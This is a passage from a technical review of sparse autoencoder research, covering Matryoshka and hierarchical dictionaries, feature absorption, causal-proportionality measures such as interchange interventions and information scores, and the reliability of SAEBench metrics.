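|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 | 11.0% |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 | 11.2% |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 | 11.5% |
| Matching pursuit | None | | | 6.1% |

The flat TopK SAE did better than one might expect. About a third of its latents formed a hierarchy, and parents were usually more general than their children. However, parents were seldom active together with a child, and their activation strengths rarely matched. The Matryoshka design of Bussmann and colleagues improved on this but learned mostly broad latents, with no clear difference in generality between parents and children. The other Matryoshka design keeps one dictionary size and varies how many active latents it may use, from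 the strongest 64 upwards. Only this design produced a hierarchy with many latents below the second level. The sixth design, which sorts latents into groups with different sparsity weights, did no better than TopK.

The H-SAE satisfied the requirements on joint activity by construction but failed on meaning, because nearly all its children were less specific than their parents, usually for lack of a coherent subject. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no evident connection with either. The H-SAE also reconstructed the activations less well than TopK on all three networks, contrary to Muchane and colleagues' results on text. The amount of data might explain the disagreement. Muchane and colleagues had a billion activation vectors, while Grandien and colleagues trained on 14 million image patches for Gemma 4 and on fewer embeddings for the other networks.

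The matching-pursuit SAE produced no hierarchy on CLIP. If it had learned the intended arrangement, selecting a parent first and then the child's offset from it, the two would have been active together and the method would have linked them. When the researchers forced some links with a different similarity score, the supposed parent was active on only 12% of the child's inputs.

Absorption persisted in two forms. In the hard form, the parent is off when the child is on. The 90% threshold excludes most such pairs from the hierarchy, so a good implication score is weak evidence that hard absorption is absent. In the soft form, both latents are active, but the parent's activation is weaker when the child's is stronger, much like the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues produced in artificial data. On average, the activations of parents and children rose together, but every design had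 many families in which they moved in opposite directions. The Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption but remained prone to soft absorption. A difference in strength is not always a fault, as Grandien and colleagues note. A network can be sure that an image shows an egg and less sure that the egg is a chicken's.

Their examples also show that a family can pass the tests for reasons other than generality. One parent, for birds, includes angels, presumably because of the wings. Another groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, which share little except the word "pool". In the deepest hierarchy, about 1,700 latents were active together with a sibling on more than half of the images that activated either. Some of the extra depth may therefore come from near-duplicates. These results are for images, and the same tests on text might come out differently.

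### Do the same coarse latents come back?

A coarse latent would be a better candidate for a real feature of the network if it appeared again after retraining. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the observation that Matryoshka latents vary between training runs and sparsity levels, and try to extract a stable set. They began with a published Matryoshka SAE of about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and scored each latent in its smallest prefix. If *a* is the latent's activation on a token, *d* its direction, and *g* the gradient of Gemma's next-token loss with respect to the activations, the score on that token is

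$$|a\,(g \cdot d)|$$

The score estimates how much the prediction depends on a latent. For each latent, the researchers took a high quantile of the score over many tokens, then kept the smallest set of latents that made up 90% of the total of these values. They copied these latents' encoder directions into a new SAE, froze them, trained everything else from scratch and selected again. After seven rounds of 500 million tokens each, 197 latents had survived the last two selections.

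The core contains only 197 of 65,000 latents, but this doesn't show that the rest are unstable, because only latents in the smallest prefix could be selected. The 197 also didn't reappear independently in every run, since each round inherited the previous round's encoder directions. As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE with a core of random directions. It almost stopped using them, whereas the SAE with the distilled core continued to use its own. This is a weak test, and a core of ordinary learned latents that had failed the selection would have been a stricter control.

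Sparsity has a more troubling effect. When the SAE could use only 20 to 80 latents per token, few of the selected latents carried over from one round to the next. More carried over at intermediate settings, and the researchers used 320 latents per token. The absorption result for Matryoshka SAEs was at an L0 of 40, within the range where the important coarse latents changed most between rounds. So a dictionary can have a clean latent for each first letter while much of the rest of its coarse level depends on the run.

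SAEs built on the distilled core had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but labels predicted their latents' activity much less accurately at the lowest sparsity settings. Even when a latent's encoder direction is frozen, the inputs it activates on and what it contributes can change, because training still sets its threshold and decoder direction.

### The order of the latents

The loss of a Matryoshka SAE puts the latents that most reduce the reconstruction error in the early groups, regardless of how general they are. For a feature that no other latent covers, the reduction is roughly the share of inputs on which it is present times its squared strength. Suppose the word "the" is 5% of tokens and the feature "chemical element" is present in one token out of 10,000, both with strength 1. A latent for "the" then lowers the average error by 0.05, and a latent for "chemical element"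 lowers it by 0.0001. The latent for "the" therefore belongs in the first prefix, though it represents a single word, and the latent for "chemical element" may end up in the last group with the one for "lithium".

Within a family, a general feature usually comes before its special cases, because it is present at least as often as any of them. The order can reverse when a special case is stronger. Suppose a general feature is present in 10% of inputs with strength 1, and a special case adds a component of strength 3 in 2% of them. Frequency times squared strength is then 0.10 for the general feature and 0.18 for the special case, so the special case comes first.

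The last group of the Gemma dictionary has 34,816 latents, more than half of the total, with no cut-off inside it. If "chemical element" and "lithium" are both in this group, nothing prevents "lithium" from absorbing "chemical element". First letters are a favourable test because every word has one and each letter is common enough to get a place in an early group. The absorption rate of 0.05 may therefore understate the problem for rarer general features such as "deception", which safety researchers often care about.

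The designer also decides where the cut-offs go. Bussmann and colleagues tried three, five and ten groups in smaller training runs. With three groups, Gemma made better predictions from the reconstruction, but there was more absorption. Ten groups reduced absorption slightly further but clearly worsened both the predictions and the interpretability of the latents. Giving the smaller prefixes less weight made the results more like those of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Drawing the cut-offs at random for each batch gave similar or slightly worse results than fixing them, though this comparison used a dictionary of only about 16,000 latents.

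The Tree SAE leaves more to training but uses the same standard. It periodically reassigns dead latents to the parents with the most accumulated reconstruction loss per child. A parent therefore gains children when it is active often or when its inputs are hard to reconstruct, regardless of how many subkinds its concept has. The five groups used for Gemma were likewise a compromise between benchmark scores, and nobody has shown that Gemma's features come in five levels.

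## How can one test which feature is proportionate to a behaviour?

A researcher can test which feature a behaviour depends on by changing the neural network's activations and observing how the behaviour changes. The dictionary alone doesn't show this, even if it contains both a general latent and its special cases. Similarly, we know that Sophie's pecking depended on red and Alice's on scarlet only because the example stipulates how each bird would respond to other colours.

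### Four steps and two faults

1. Fix the behaviour and its contrast. A model that writes "The" could have written "the" or "A" instead, and each alternative makes a different explanandum. The choice also settles what to measure, such as how much higher the model scores "The" than "the".
2. List candidate causes at several grains. They can be single latents from small and large dictionaries, or sets of latents treated as one unit.
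3. Intervene on each candidate, on inputs where it is present and on inputs where it is absent.
4. Check for two faults. A candidate is too broad if some of its instances lack the effect, and too narrow if the effect survives without it.

To check whether scarlet is too narrow to explain the pecking, one should replace it with crimson rather than remove it. Removing everything a scarlet latent contributes may leave the network with no colour at all, and Sophie would not peck at a colourless target either. The pecking would stop, but that would not make scarlet a better explanation than red.

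Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe an operation that does this. An interchange intervention sets some of a network's variables to the values they would have on a different input. If we apply the idea to a set *S* of latents, the swap is

$$x' = x_b + \sum_{i \in S} \big(f_i(x_s) - f_i(x_b)\big)\, d_i$$

where *x*ᵦ is the activation vector of the input we are changing and *x*ₛ comes from the input that supplies the new values. Steering can push a latent to strengths that no text produces, whereas a swap uses only values that some real input gives it.

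Geiger and colleagues use such interventions to define when a simple causal model is an abstraction of a more complicated one, such as a neural network. The simple model may ignore distinctions among the network's states, as long as matching interventions on the model and the network have matching results. In one of their examples, a variable in the simple model records only whether two units of a small network have the same value. A candidate cause can therefore be any way of grouping the states of several latents, and the cause at the right level of detail may not correspond to a single latent in any dictionary.

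### An invented example: capital letters

Suppose that 80% of the tokens in a text are words, 10% are commas, 6% are periods, 2% are question marks and 2% are exclamation marks. Suppose also that a language model capitalises the next word exactly when the current token ends a sentence. A real model would also have to capitalise names.

The cause of the capital could be that the token is a punctuation mark, a sentence-ending mark, or a period. "Punctuation mark" is too broad, because half of all punctuation marks here are commas. If we swap a comma's state into a sentence that had a period, the token still counts as punctuation but the capital disappears. "Period" is too narrow, because 40% of capitals follow a question mark or an exclamation mark. If we swap in a question mark's state, the token no longer counts as a period but the capital remains. "Sentence-ending mark" is neither too broad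 nor too narrow.

If we had ablated the period's whole state instead, the capital would have disappeared, and "period" would have looked like the right answer.

### How much a candidate tells us about the effect

Real candidates usually have some of both faults, so it helps to measure how serious they are. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) develops a measure of a closely related idea, causal specificity. A cause is specific to its effect if setting it to different states produces different states of the effect. Coding DNA is the standard example. Different changes to its sequence lead to distinct changes in the organism, while changes to the surrounding machinery have more general effects.

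The measure is the reduction in uncertainty about the effect *Y* that comes from setting the cause *X*:

$$I(Y; \hat{X}) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \hat{X})$$

Here *H* is entropy in bits, and the hat means that an experimenter sets the value of *X*. In the example, a capital follows 10% of tokens, so *H*(*Y*) is 0.47 bits. A capital never follows a token that isn't punctuation, so no uncertainty remains in that case. A capital follows punctuation half the time, which leaves one bit of uncertainty on 20% of tokens, or 0.20 bits on average. "Punctuation" therefore carries 0.27 bits of information about the capital.

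| Variable | Information about the capital | Still unknown about the capital | Still unknown about the variable | Proportionality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation or not | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Sentence-ending mark or not | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Period or not | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Which of the five kinds of token | 0.47 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The last row shows why information alone can't pick out the proportionate cause. A variable that distinguishes all five kinds of token carries 0.47 bits, the same as "sentence-ending mark", even though whether a token is a comma or a word doesn't affect the capital. A finer variable always carries at least as much information as a coarser one whose value it determines, so a researcher who chose the most informative variable could always justify a finer one.

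The last two columns deal with excess detail. Bourrat (2019), in *Variation of Information as a Measure of One-to-One Causal Specificity*, argued that existing measures had mostly captured only one of two notions of specificity, and he proposed another for the case where each state of the cause goes with one state of the effect and vice versa. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, connect this to Woodward's two conditions for proportionality. The description of the cause should convey accurate information about when the effect would be different, which means making *H*(*Y*|*X̂*) small. It should also convey nothing else, which means making *H*(*X̂*|*Y*) small. Their score is the information as a share of the total:

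$$PROP = \frac{I(Y;\hat{X})}{I(Y;\hat{X}) + H(Y \mid \hat{X}) + H(\hat{X} \mid Y)}$$

A score of 1 means the states of the cause and the effect match one to one. The five-valued variable scores 0.44, because knowing whether there is a capital leaves 0.59 bits of uncertainty about which kind of token it was.

Putting both faults into one score can favour a variable that leaves cases out. Suppose the variable also told the words apart, and this added 10 bits for each word. It would still predict every capital, but its score would fall to about 0.05, far below the 0.41 for "period", which misses 40% of capitals. Someone who wants to know what the behaviour depends on would probably prefer the longer description that is right. A two-stage rule avoids this result by first keeping the candidates that carry the most information, then taking the one that draws the fewest distinctions. A researcher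 can start with the finest variable and merge any two values that can be swapped without changing the behaviour. In the example, commas merge with words, and the three sentence-ending marks merge with one another.

The two-stage rule is too strict for noisy systems, though. If the model capitalised 99% of the time after periods but 90% of the time after question marks and exclamation marks, treating all three as one kind would lose only about 0.003 bits, yet the rule would forbid it. Gebharter and Eronen expect such tiny differences to be common wherever many causes interact, as in the brain, and language models are presumably similar. They also show that a coarse cause can have the higher proportionality score even when the fine states behind it differ slightly in their effects. The mathematics doesn't determine how much information is worth giving up for a simpler variable, so a researcher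 who uses the two-stage rule has to decide.

Now suppose the behaviour is answering a question, and the model does this exactly when the current token is a question mark. The information each variable carries about this behaviour is 0.14 bits for "question mark", 0.07 for "sentence-ending mark", 0.05 for "punctuation" and 0.002 for "period". The text, model and candidates are the same as before, but a different candidate now carries the most information. Gebharter and Eronen found the same reversal in a causal model with four equally likely fine states grouped into two coarse ones. For an effect with two values, the coarse cause scored 1 and the fine cause 0.5. For an effect with four values, the coarse cause scored 0.5 and the fine cause 1. They conclude that one cannot decide in advance whether the coarse or the fine cause is more proportionate.

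### Observed and interventional frequencies

The figures in the table depend on how often a capital follows each kind of token and how common each kind is. Intervening can change both.

A latent could be active on exactly the sentence-ending marks even though no later layer uses its direction. In ordinary text it would carry 0.47 bits about the capital, as much as any variable can, but switching it on and off would change nothing, so it would carry no information in the interventional sense. Dictionaries contain many latents that are active together, and we can't determine from the observed frequencies which of them the network uses.

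Another difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each state, because interventions have no natural frequency. Griffiths and colleagues show that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. Observed text provides this distribution, but in an experiment the experimenter has to choose one, as *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) points out. Gebharter and Eronen weight the states by how often they occur without intervention. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024), which deals with choosing coarse variables, gives every intervention on the fine variables the same weight.

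With equal weights for the five kinds of token, "sentence-ending mark" carries 0.97 bits of information about the behaviour, "punctuation" 0.32 and "period" 0.17. "Sentence-ending mark" would score highest under any weights that gave every kind of token some share, because the feature and the behaviour can each be predicted exactly from the other. The order of the two faulty candidates depends on the weights. If commas made up 20% of tokens and words 70%, "punctuation" would fall from 0.27 to 0.19 bits, while "period" would stay at 0.23. Since every candidate in a real SAE is probably faulty to some degree, the choice of weights could decide which one scores highest.

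Equal weights also depend on how finely we divide the states. If we split "words" into nouns, verbs and others, the weight of each punctuation mark drops from one fifth to one seventh. Observed frequencies are better for explaining what usually drives a model's behaviour, while equal weights are better for measuring how much control a candidate would give someone who could set it at will.

Another difference is that *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* compares the uncertainty after an intervention with the uncertainty in the undisturbed system, so the gain can be negative, unlike mutual information. For example, if a latent is almost never active and the model's output is normally predictable, forcing the latent on may make the output less predictable. A negative gain would then suggest that the experiment has pushed the network into an unusual state.

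### When an intervention on a latent moves other features

Feature absorption breaks the assumption we have made so far, that we can change a candidate without changing anything else. Let *p* be the direction for "sentence-ending mark" and *c* the direction for what is special to question marks. As in the earlier calculation for dogs and labradors, an SAE with absorption represents a question mark with a single latent pointing along *p* + *c*, and the general latent stays off. Steering with the question-mark latent adds *p* and *c* in equal amounts. If capitals depend only on *p* and answering only on *c*, steering with this latent produces both.

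The table shows what happens when we intervene on the activations for a question mark, which are *p* + *c*.

| Intervention | Activations afterwards | Capital? | Answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the general latent | *p* + *c* | Yes | Yes |
| Ablate the question-mark latent | 0 | No | No |
| Subtract *p* | *c* | No | Yes |
| Subtract *c* | *p* | Yes | No |

Going by the two ablations, the question-mark latent appears to cause both behaviours and the general latent neither. Subtracting the directions separately gives the right answer, but it requires knowing *p*. The general latent's decoder direction may be a good enough estimate of *p* if absorption is the only fault. If feature hedging has also affected that direction, the researcher would need a probe to estimate *p*.

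Swaps can go wrong here too. If we copy only the general latent's value from a period to a question mark, we add *p* to *p* + *c* and get 2*p* + *c*. No real input has this combination of latent values, although each value occurs on real inputs. Copying both latents' values gives *p*, as it should. A researcher who suspects absorption should therefore swap the whole family at once. These predictions come from the arithmetic of a two-feature example, and steering a real model may have other effects, because later layers don't respond to directions one at a time.

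### Effects divided among several latents

An effect may also look too small because several latents share it, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* derives for attention scores. The results can be even more misleading if the network responds to a threshold. Suppose that two latents each supply half of *p*, and that the model capitalises whenever at least 0.4 of *p* is present. Removing either latent leaves 0.5 of *p*, so the model still capitalises and each latent appears irrelevant, although removing both stops the capitalisation. If the threshold were 0.8 instead, removing either latent would stop it, and each would look like the whole cause.

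For this reason the candidates have to include sets of latents, and there are too many sets to test them all. Twenty latents form more than a million sets. Researchers therefore have to group latents by some other standard, such as similar directions or similar estimated effects. But similar directions can belong to unrelated features, so a poorly chosen set might combine the latents that matter with others that don't, and it would fail the test as too broad.

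### What ablation leaves in place

Ablating a latent leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in the activations, and that error may contain part of the feature. If the SAE captures only 70% of *p*, ablating the sentence-ending latent leaves 0.3 of *p* in the activations, which may be enough for the model to keep capitalising. The latent then looks too narrow, but the behaviour survives because the dictionary missed part of the feature. One can check for this by removing the contributions of all the latents at once. If the behaviour survives that, no set of latents at that place in the network can fully explain it.

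Ablation also does not test when a latent becomes active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* explains that ablation removes what the latent writes into the activations, so it tests claims about the decoder and not the encoder. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ considerably. In the SAEs the paper examined for the language model Gemma 2 9B, their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, and about 0.55 in early layers. It was much lower in SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. A latent with a clean "period" direction in the decoder may still activate on some commas, so a researcher has to check its activity on many inputs as well as its effects.

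Removing any sizeable vector from a network's activations might change the output, so these tests need a control. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* selected latents that its method associated with particular tokens and paired each with a control latent. The control was active at the same position, had a decoder vector within 5% of the same length, and failed all the criteria for a clear token-level meaning. The paper then ablated each latent and measured the change in the score of the selected latent's top token. In 16 comparisons across layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the selected latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls. The selected latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

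The gap is large, but the comparison favours the selected latents in two ways. Each selected latent was tested on the text where it was most active, while the control latent only had to be active there, so ablating the selected latent may have removed a longer vector. The outcome was also the score of a token chosen for the selected latent, although the paper found a large difference in the change to the whole distribution of predictions too. For a test of proportionality, a better control would be a sibling of the candidate, such as the question-mark latent for the period latent, because the aim is to choose between coarse and fine latents, not just to show that a latent has some effect.

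### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis fails

A single score tells us how often a candidate fails but not where. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method for finding out where. It starts with a hypothesis about which variable the network uses and a place in the activations that might represent it. Researchers usually score such a hypothesis by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction. Li and colleagues use the individual swaps instead:

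1. Keep only the inputs that the model handles correctly, so that its own mistakes don't count against the hypothesis.
2. Find the part of the activations that best fits the hypothesised variable, for example by training a rotation of the activation space and swapping a few of the rotated dimensions.
3. Swap this part between every pair of inputs, in both directions, and link the pairs for which both outputs match the prediction. Then search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
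4. Train a classifier to predict from an input's properties whether it belongs to the group. The properties can be human labels or the activations of SAE latents.

In the capital letter example, if the hypothesis were that the model capitalises after punctuation, words and sentence-ending marks would all be linked to one another, and commas would be linked to nothing. Question marks and exclamation marks would be left out if the hypothesis were that the model capitalises after periods. The leftover inputs show which distinction is missing and whether the candidate was too broad or too narrow. But if the hypothesis distinguished all five kinds of token, every pair would pass. Like the information measure, this method can't detect excess detail, so it needs the same rule about preferring fewer distinctions.

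Li and colleagues first tried the method on a logic task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to judge whether (A and B) or C is true, where A, B and C each state whether two of the input tokens are the same or different. They began with one variable, the final answer, and swapping it at one place in layer 7 gave the predicted output about 78% of the time. The method divided the inputs into those where "A and B" is false and those where it is true. When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so a place that represents only C can be mistaken for one that represents the whole answer. The missing variable was "A and B", and repeating the procedure on it uncovered A. The researchers concluded that the model computes (A and B) or C, not the logically equivalent (A or C) and (B or C).

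Both groups of inputs had high accuracy, but the two results aren't equally strong evidence. When "A and B" is true, the final answer is true whatever C is, so swapping C between such inputs could hardly produce a wrong prediction. High accuracy within a group is good evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicts that some swaps in the group will change the output.

In a second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered who had filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs passed. The main group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one, while questions about the middle statements failed. Earlier work had found this pattern by hand, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a known failure.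 A rule based on position alone selected inputs on which 90% of swaps gave the predicted output. A classifier based on SAE latents raised this to 98%, which suggests that the model's activations show more accurately than position does where the hypothesis holds.

In the third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for a part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents the language people speak in a city, separately from its country, continent and other attributes. Swapping the part they found gave the right output only 14.3% of the time. The method picked out a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones, each with about 98% accuracy, and left the rest together. The researchers concluded that this part of the activations separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general. However, swapping one English-speaking city for another doesn't change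 the correct answer, so even a part with no influence on the output would have done well within that group. The failures between groups are therefore more informative. A classifier using SAE latents reproduced the division with 90% accuracy, but the descriptions of the latents it relied on most were only loosely related to the languages, and reading the cities in each group showed the pattern much more quickly.

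The method needs a task and a starting hypothesis about the cause, which it then refines. Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable, and they expect large consistent groups to be harder to find when several variables interact. A behaviour that depends on dozens of split latents would be a difficult case, because small errors in each swap could add up until few pairs of inputs passed.

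## Does any one dictionary size work best across tasks?

Testing for proportionality requires candidate latents, which researchers often take from dictionaries that others have trained. Gemma Scope, for example, has dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B ranging from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents. Researchers therefore have to pick a size before they know which features matter, but that choice would be easy if one size worked best for every task.

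In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs on eight tests. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of the much smaller Pythia-160M. They also scored Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents, on three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows how the results for flat designs changed as the dictionary grew.

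| Test | What it measures | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's copy of its activations | Better |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written label predicts when a latent is active | Better |
| Sparse probing | How well one latent, or a few, can identify a labelled concept | Little difference |
| Absorption | How much of a word's first letter comes from latents other than the letter's own | Worse |
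| Spurious-correlation removal | Whether ablating the gender latents, for example, stops a classifier from relying on gender | Worse for most designs |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating one class's latents harms only the classifier for that class | Worse in Gemma Scope |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and nothing else | Varies with the layer |

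Unlearning scores in the last layer tested were near zero at every dictionary size, so size can be irrelevant when the layer is poorly chosen. Matryoshka SAEs were again the main exception to these trends.

### Why the largest dictionaries score well

Loss recovered and automated interpretability both favour large dictionaries, but neither score shows that the extra latents help to explain a behaviour. Loss recovered compares the model's prediction loss in three conditions:

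$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

Here *H*ₒᵣᵢg is the loss of the intact model, *H*\* is its loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and *H*₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. If these losses are 2, 2.5 and 12, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dictionary with one latent per input, the extreme that unlimited splitting leads to, could get a perfect score without explaining anything.

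For automated interpretability, GPT-4o-mini writes a label for a latent, then uses it to judge which of 14 passages activate the latent. Four do, and the other ten are random text. If it labelled a lithium latent "chemical elements", the label would still pick out the right four passages, because random text rarely mentions other elements such as sodium. Latents that are easy to describe therefore score well, and the test does not check whether a label is too broad, which is one of the two faults a proportionality test looks for.

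### Why they score badly on isolating a concept

In the spurious-correlation removal task, ablating the gender latents should help a biased classifier identify professions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 95%, the score is 20/35, or 0.57.

Karvonen and colleagues, who mostly ablated 20 latents, suspect that feature splitting lowers the scores of larger dictionaries. If gender occupies 10 latents in a small dictionary and 40 in a large one, ablating 20 latents could remove all of it from the small one but only half from the large one. Because 20 latents are also a smaller share of a large dictionary, they repeated the test with 5 to 500 latents. Most flat designs still did worse at the larger size, although the original ReLU design improved.

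The absorption score is measured along the direction of a probe for each first letter. If the latents for S supply 3 units of the S direction on a word and other latents supply 1 unit, the score is 0.25. Unlike the measure in Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiments, it needs no ablation, so it works in every layer. It also detects cases in which several latents share the letter. But the default settings require no minimum similarity between a latent and the probe, so small accidental overlaps with the S direction also count as absorption. Wider dictionaries still score higher, in line with the earlier finding that they absorb more.

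### Sparsity and training change the comparison

We can't judge a width without also fixing L0. Karvonen and colleagues averaged over L0 values from 40 to 200 when they plotted scores against width, but the best L0 differed widely between their tests. Labels were often better at a low L0, whereas reconstruction and absorption improved at a high one. Targeted probe perturbation did best above 400, although researchers normally use 20 to 200. Because no single value is best for every task, they recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

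Some of the weaknesses of the 65,000-latent SAEs could come from too little training. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues caution that larger dictionaries may need more. Results also differed between models. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs in spurious-correlation removal did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions poorly.

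### How reliable are the scores?

David Chanin, who worked on SAEBench and led the first-letter experiments, later audited the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He scored one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed. From the spread in scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, for the difference to be reliable.

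| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one latent, 113 data sets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing with one latent, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious-correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

SAEBench originally used the five-dataset version of sparse probing, so noise could have hidden a real but modest effect of width. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

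Two of the tests, spurious-correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, have a worse problem than noise. When Chanin ablated 500 latents, their scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer, which would mean that training makes SAEs worse. He also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and checked whether SAEs that matched those features more closely got higher scores. For spurious-correlation removal, the correlation between match and score was +0.65 with 10 latents ablated, −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 latents, a perfect SAE made from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

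This undermines the check in which Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of ablated latents. Ablating many latents should have given large dictionaries a fair chance, but better SAEs score worse at those settings. It also weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since Bussmann and colleagues relied partly on the same two tests. The absorption results are unaffected, because the audit left them out. Chanin did not set out to compare dictionary sizes, so his results cast doubt on the evidence that isolation gets worse with width, but they don't show that it improves.

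For some tasks, it may be best not to use an SAE. Chanin cites Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that classifiers trained on SAE latents did worse than logistic regression on the model's activations, even when data were scarce or labels were noisy. He also cites Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that steering with SAE latents worked less well than prompting the model or adding the difference between its average activations on two sets of texts. But all these alternatives need someone to name the concept in advance.

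### More latents, but how many affect the output?

A large dictionary offers more candidate causes only if the extra latents affect what the network does. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, use "representational capacity" for the number of latents that fire and "causal capacity" for the number whose perturbation changes the model's behaviour. They relate causal capacity to a property of the network itself, the causal dimensionality κ of a layer:

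$$\Sigma = \text{mean}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big], \qquad \kappa = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar{\lambda}_i \ln \bar{\lambda}_i\Big)$$

*J*(*x*) records how much a small change in each entry of the activation vector would change each of the model's output scores on input *x*. The λ̄ᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ, scaled to sum to 1, and show how influence is divided among directions. If ten directions influenced the output equally and the others had no influence, κ would be 10. κ cannot exceed the number of dimensions, which is 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B.

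Calculating κ directly takes too much compute, so Sarkar and Deka count latents instead. They estimate each latent's influence from its activation and a gradient, much as Martin-Linares and Ling did, and average the estimates over 200 prompts. They set a threshold that the top 2% of latents pass in a dictionary of 16,384, then apply the same threshold to larger Gemma Scope dictionaries with a similar L0.

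| Latents in dictionary | Latents above the threshold | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 2.0% |
| 32,768 | 240 | 0.73% |
| 65,536 | 171 | 0.26% |
| 131,072 | 532 | 0.41% |
| 262,144 | 488 | 0.19% |
| 524,288 | 763 | 0.15% |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 0.14% |

As the dictionary grew 64-fold, the number of latents active on more than one token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold, and the number above the threshold grew only 4.35-fold. Sarkar and Deka conclude that most of the extra latents in a wide dictionary describe the activations without adding new influence on the output.

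Differences in sparsity could have reversed this conclusion. In a second set of dictionaries, the standard Gemma Scope ones, L0 was not held constant, and the number of influential latents rose 88-fold, from 328 to 28,801, faster than the dictionaries grew. Sarkar and Deka regard that result as an artefact of the changing L0, but anyone who compared these dictionaries without checking L0 would have concluded that wider dictionaries find influential latents at an increasing rate.

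The growth in the count also depends on the threshold. The count grew 3-fold at three times the original threshold, 12-fold at 0.3 times, and 21-fold at a tenth, where it grew more than the number of active latents did. They had specified in advance that growth should stay below 10-fold at four of five thresholds, but it did so at only three, so they report the check as a failure. In a similar sweep in an appendix, growth stayed between 4.0- and 4.7-fold even at a quarter of the original threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold figure.

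Splitting by itself can also lower the count. Suppose a red latent has an average influence four times the threshold, and a larger dictionary replaces it with eight equally common shades that are never active together. Each shade then averages half the threshold, so the count drops from one to zero, although the network depends on colour as much as before. Sarkar and Deka attribute the dip at 65,536 latents to such splitting, but the same effect could hold the count down at every larger size. Averaging can also hide a strong effect on a few inputs. A lithium latent might matter a great deal in texts about lithium but have almost no influence on average over 200 general prompts.

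Sarkar and Deka fitted a curve to the four largest dictionaries and estimate that the count would level off at about 1,990, but the interval runs from 545 to 5,130, so the data hardly constrain the estimate. In an artificial test with 50 known influential directions, their trained SAEs recovered none. The count is therefore at best a rough measure of how much influence a dictionary spreads and over how many latents, and it cannot identify the features that cause a behaviour.

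### When a middle size was best

The best dictionary size depends heavily on what "best" means. *Med-SegLens*, the medical-imaging study, preferred the middle of its three dictionary sizes based on reconstruction error, explained variance, the share of dead latents, and how interpretable the latents looked. These criteria describe the dictionary but don't measure how useful it is for changing what the model does.

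The paper's main experiments changed the model, and they used only the middle dictionary. In one, a network trained to outline tumour regions in adults' brain scans marked too much swelling in children's scans. Suppressing the latents for swelling raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 39.4% to 74.2%. We don't know whether a smaller or larger dictionary would have corrected more errors. The middle dictionary had several latents per tumour class, which differed in location, shape and scale, and a single broad latent for swelling might have been easier to suppress.

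### Training for the output instead of the activations

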